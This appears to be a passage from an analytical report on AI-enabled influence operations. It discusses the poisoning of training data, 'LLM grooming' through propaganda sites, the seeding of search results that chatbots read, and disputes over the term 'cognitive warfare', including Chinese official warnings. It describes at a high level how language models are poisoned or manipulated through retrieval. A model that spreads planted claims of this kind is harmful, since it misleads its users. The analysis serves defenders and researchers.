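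### Propaganda, hacking and poisoning under one name

*AI Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Makanju and Shao, defines its subject as strategic competition through the deliberate manipulation of algorithms, datasets, AI-generated content or AI services. The manipulation may aim to influence decisions, military command, behaviour or what whole populations think. The definition covers a backdoor in targeting software, a deepfake of a general and a rented chatbot that writes spam.

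Defenders need to distinguish between poisoned models, break-ins and false news sites because the remedies have little in common. A ministry might have to retrain or replace a poisoned model, but it would respond to a break-in by fixing the vulnerability and changing passwords, and to a false news site by publishing better information. The law also distinguishes between them.

There is a reasonable case for studying theft, forgery and the manipulation of chatbots together, since a single opponent may use all three. Someone might steal a ministry's emails, publish altered copies and count on chatbots to summarise them. If a separate team handled each part, none of them might notice the connection. Hershkovitz offers a way to follow such an operation while keeping its parts distinct. He compares an AI system to a three-storey building, with data at the bottom, algorithms in the middle and applications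 at the top, and traces how damage on one floor affects the others. His model covers criminals, commercial competitors and insiders as well as states. Hanhijärvi, by contrast, leaves cyberattacks and electronic warfare out of her study.

### Volume and effect

Wang and colleagues test their definition on an episode from January 2026. Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, accused China of using 5 to 10 million fake accounts to fill Chinese-language searches with pornographic spam during political unrest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attackers distorted users' decisions, reduced trust in X and achieved their strategic aims. They present no survey of users and no comparison with people who had not seen the spam, and Bier's figure, if correct, measures only the size of the operation.

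Wang and colleagues also cite the 250-document study as showing that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise large models. But 100 were too few in the study's main experiment, and its models were fairly small.

An attacker can sometimes succeed through volume alone. A censor who fills a page of search results with spam keeps people from finding the posts underneath, even if nobody reads or believes the spam. The same might happen to a chatbot that reads only the first ten results. A researcher could test this by checking what had disappeared from the results, which is much easier than finding out what users think.

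Outside such cases, the number of pages an attacker publishes is a poor guide to their influence on chatbots. CCTV's insider needed just over ten articles to get a chatbot to recommend an imaginary wristband, while a network that publishes millions of articles a year supplied only 1 per cent of the hostile citations in Latvia. This is not a controlled comparison, because the chatbots and subjects differed. But it suggests that defenders should pay more attention to how many other pages exist on a subject than to an attacker's total output.

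### Models and beliefs

Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, describes LLM grooming as a process in which propagandists "gradually convince perpetually updating models that those falsehoods are factual". But models don't update perpetually. When a chatbot repeats a new claim between training runs, the claim has usually come from retrieval, which doesn't change the model.

Talk of belief can also suggest that models are more consistent than they are. A person who believed that Berlin was the capital of France would act on that belief, but in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, decisions based on the poisoned models' answers rarely matched the planted claim. An attacker therefore could not rely on such a claim to govern everything the model did.

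Like military writers, machine-learning researchers write of planting "beliefs" in models, as Zhang and colleagues did. The word is harmless when they define it as a tendency to give certain answers, but it causes problems when writers also borrow methods meant for persuading people. American joint doctrine avoids this problem because its definition of relevant actors does not require beliefs.

### Critics of cognitive warfare

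The label "cognitive warfare" poses a similar difficulty because it can refer to propaganda, to overloading a commander with information, or to both. *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a systematic review, traces the term back to a 1996 publication but finds that 94 per cent of the scholarly literature has appeared since 2021. It concludes that the ambiguity is holding back political and legal responses as well as theory. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, the US Congress required the Pentagon to define the term and explain how it relates to existing activities such as psychological operations.

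Žilinčík's *Cognitive warfare* (2026) is the most thorough scholarly criticism of the concept. He argues that it misrepresents the problem, confuses the parts of a strategy, and explains little about how thoughts lead to behaviour. In the tradition of strategic theory he follows, war requires violence on both sides, so a peacetime propaganda campaign is not war. He also criticises NATO's writers for treating the human mind as a weapon, a target and a battlefield at once. A planner who cannot tell the means from the effect will struggle to judge whether an operation has succeeded.

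He prefers to call such campaigns attempted subversion and to sort them by the emotion they exploit, such as fear, anger or hatred. This would help the election commission. The minibus story works through fear, so a detailed rebuttal that repeats the number of dead might do less to get people to vote than a visible, reassuring presence at the polling stations. His approach is less useful to the engineer, because a chatbot doesn't repeat the story out of fear. It also still assumes a hostile actor.

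Livieratos's main objection, in his essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, is that the new name hides old failures. He thinks the Pentagon has renamed influence operations several times without dealing with their unpopularity, the difficulty of measuring them, or the lack of any organisation to protect their budgets, though he does not think the operations are useless. Congress cut the military's information operations budget by 74 per cent between 2009 and 2015, while overall operational spending rose.

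*Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) defends NATO's concept of cognitive warfare and argues that critics have misread it. It defines cognitive warfare as "the fight itself", the contest that propaganda, information operations and similar activities serve, rather than as another activity or a new name for them. This definition may help an alliance coordinate its press officers, intelligence staff and planners, but it makes the concept less useful for classifying incidents. Nobody could examine a poisoned dataset or a misleading chatbot answer and determine whether it belonged to a contest this broad. Defenders learn much more about an incident from terms such as "seeding" or "indirect prompt injection".

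### Publicity for attackers

Warnings about hostile propaganda can exaggerate the influence of the people who produce it. Alena Radina, writing for the Australian university UTS (2025), asks whether "AI grooming" has become a moral panic and quotes John Mark Dougan's boast that his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". It is unclear what that percentage could mean, but it resembles the rates of about a third that NewsGuard had published.

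When Radina asked ChatGPT and Copilot a general question about Russia's motives, neither cited a Pravda site, and both rejected two of the false stories from NewsGuard's audit. Radina calls this test anecdotal, but a headline claiming that a third of AI is under Russian influence would help a propagandist impress a client in Moscow, and might make others doubt a chatbot's correct answers.

Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. TildeOpen's developers could remove the Pravda network from their training data because researchers had identified its sites and published their findings. Analysts can also report an operation without exaggerating the abilities of the state behind it. Hanhijärvi, for example, finds that Russia's AI ambitions exceed its capabilities, at least in the short term, and that its influence operators mostly use tools available on the open market.

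### China's warnings about foreign poisoning

Chinese officials describe the threat in much the same terms as Western officials do, but with the West as the attacker. In July 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that "anti-China hostile forces" could use biased data or manipulated algorithms to incite unrest (Global Times, 2025). The ministry said it had found foreign actors running large numbers of social media accounts, but that is a different activity from poisoning a model. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reported that the ministry called contaminated training data a fundamental challenge to AI safety the following month.

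The ministry returned to the subject in April 2026, a few weeks after the Apollo-9 broadcast. In a text published by Wang (2026) in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (roughly, "Polluted data, manipulated rankings: the AI you trust may already have been poisoned!"), the ministry described false product reviews as polluting AI's "cognitive system" and warned that hostile forces abroad "may" use GEO to spread political rumours and attack the Communist Party. The Cipher Brief makes a similar argument, also moving from the wristband example to the threat of a hostile state. It supports that step with leaked Russian plans, whereas the ministry names no foreign operation.

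The ministry's other publications are a reason for caution. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, finds that its online campaigns try to make citizens suspicious of foreigners, especially Westerners. But the fear of foreign data poisoning isn't absurd. A Chinese official could cite Conti's essay on covert data poisoning as evidence of American intentions, just as Western analysts cite articles in the Chinese military press. Both would be citing proposals that nobody has shown either country to have carried out.

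The China Media Project is more concerned about how the Chinese government uses the fear of "AI poisoning". The project places the term in a long tradition of official language that treats unwelcome speech as contamination and the state as the cure. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a senior member of China's national advisory body, listed "model poisoning" alongside "value infiltration", a phrase associated with hostile Western influence. In an earlier post, the security ministry warned of models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". A government that defines poisoning this way can use a consumer protection campaign to remove political views it dislikes, and China's own models already carry a political slant.

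China's internet regulator has added data poisoning to a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). Data poisoning does harm consumers, and some of the official response addresses that harm directly. The trade newsletter 数据猿 reports in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* that the market regulator made manipulated AI recommendations and fake articles published in bulk priorities in enforcing advertising law. Officials can enforce a ban on fake reviews by checking whether the customers and the product exist, but to enforce a ban on "value infiltration" they would have to decide which opinions people may read.

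Democratic governments could face the same choice if they made their security services responsible for the accuracy of chatbots. In the election case, the commission could require sites and chatbots to disclose who paid for political material, and publish its own evidence that no shooting took place. It could do both without first establishing that a foreign power was involved, and without stopping a local newspaper from criticising the border guards.
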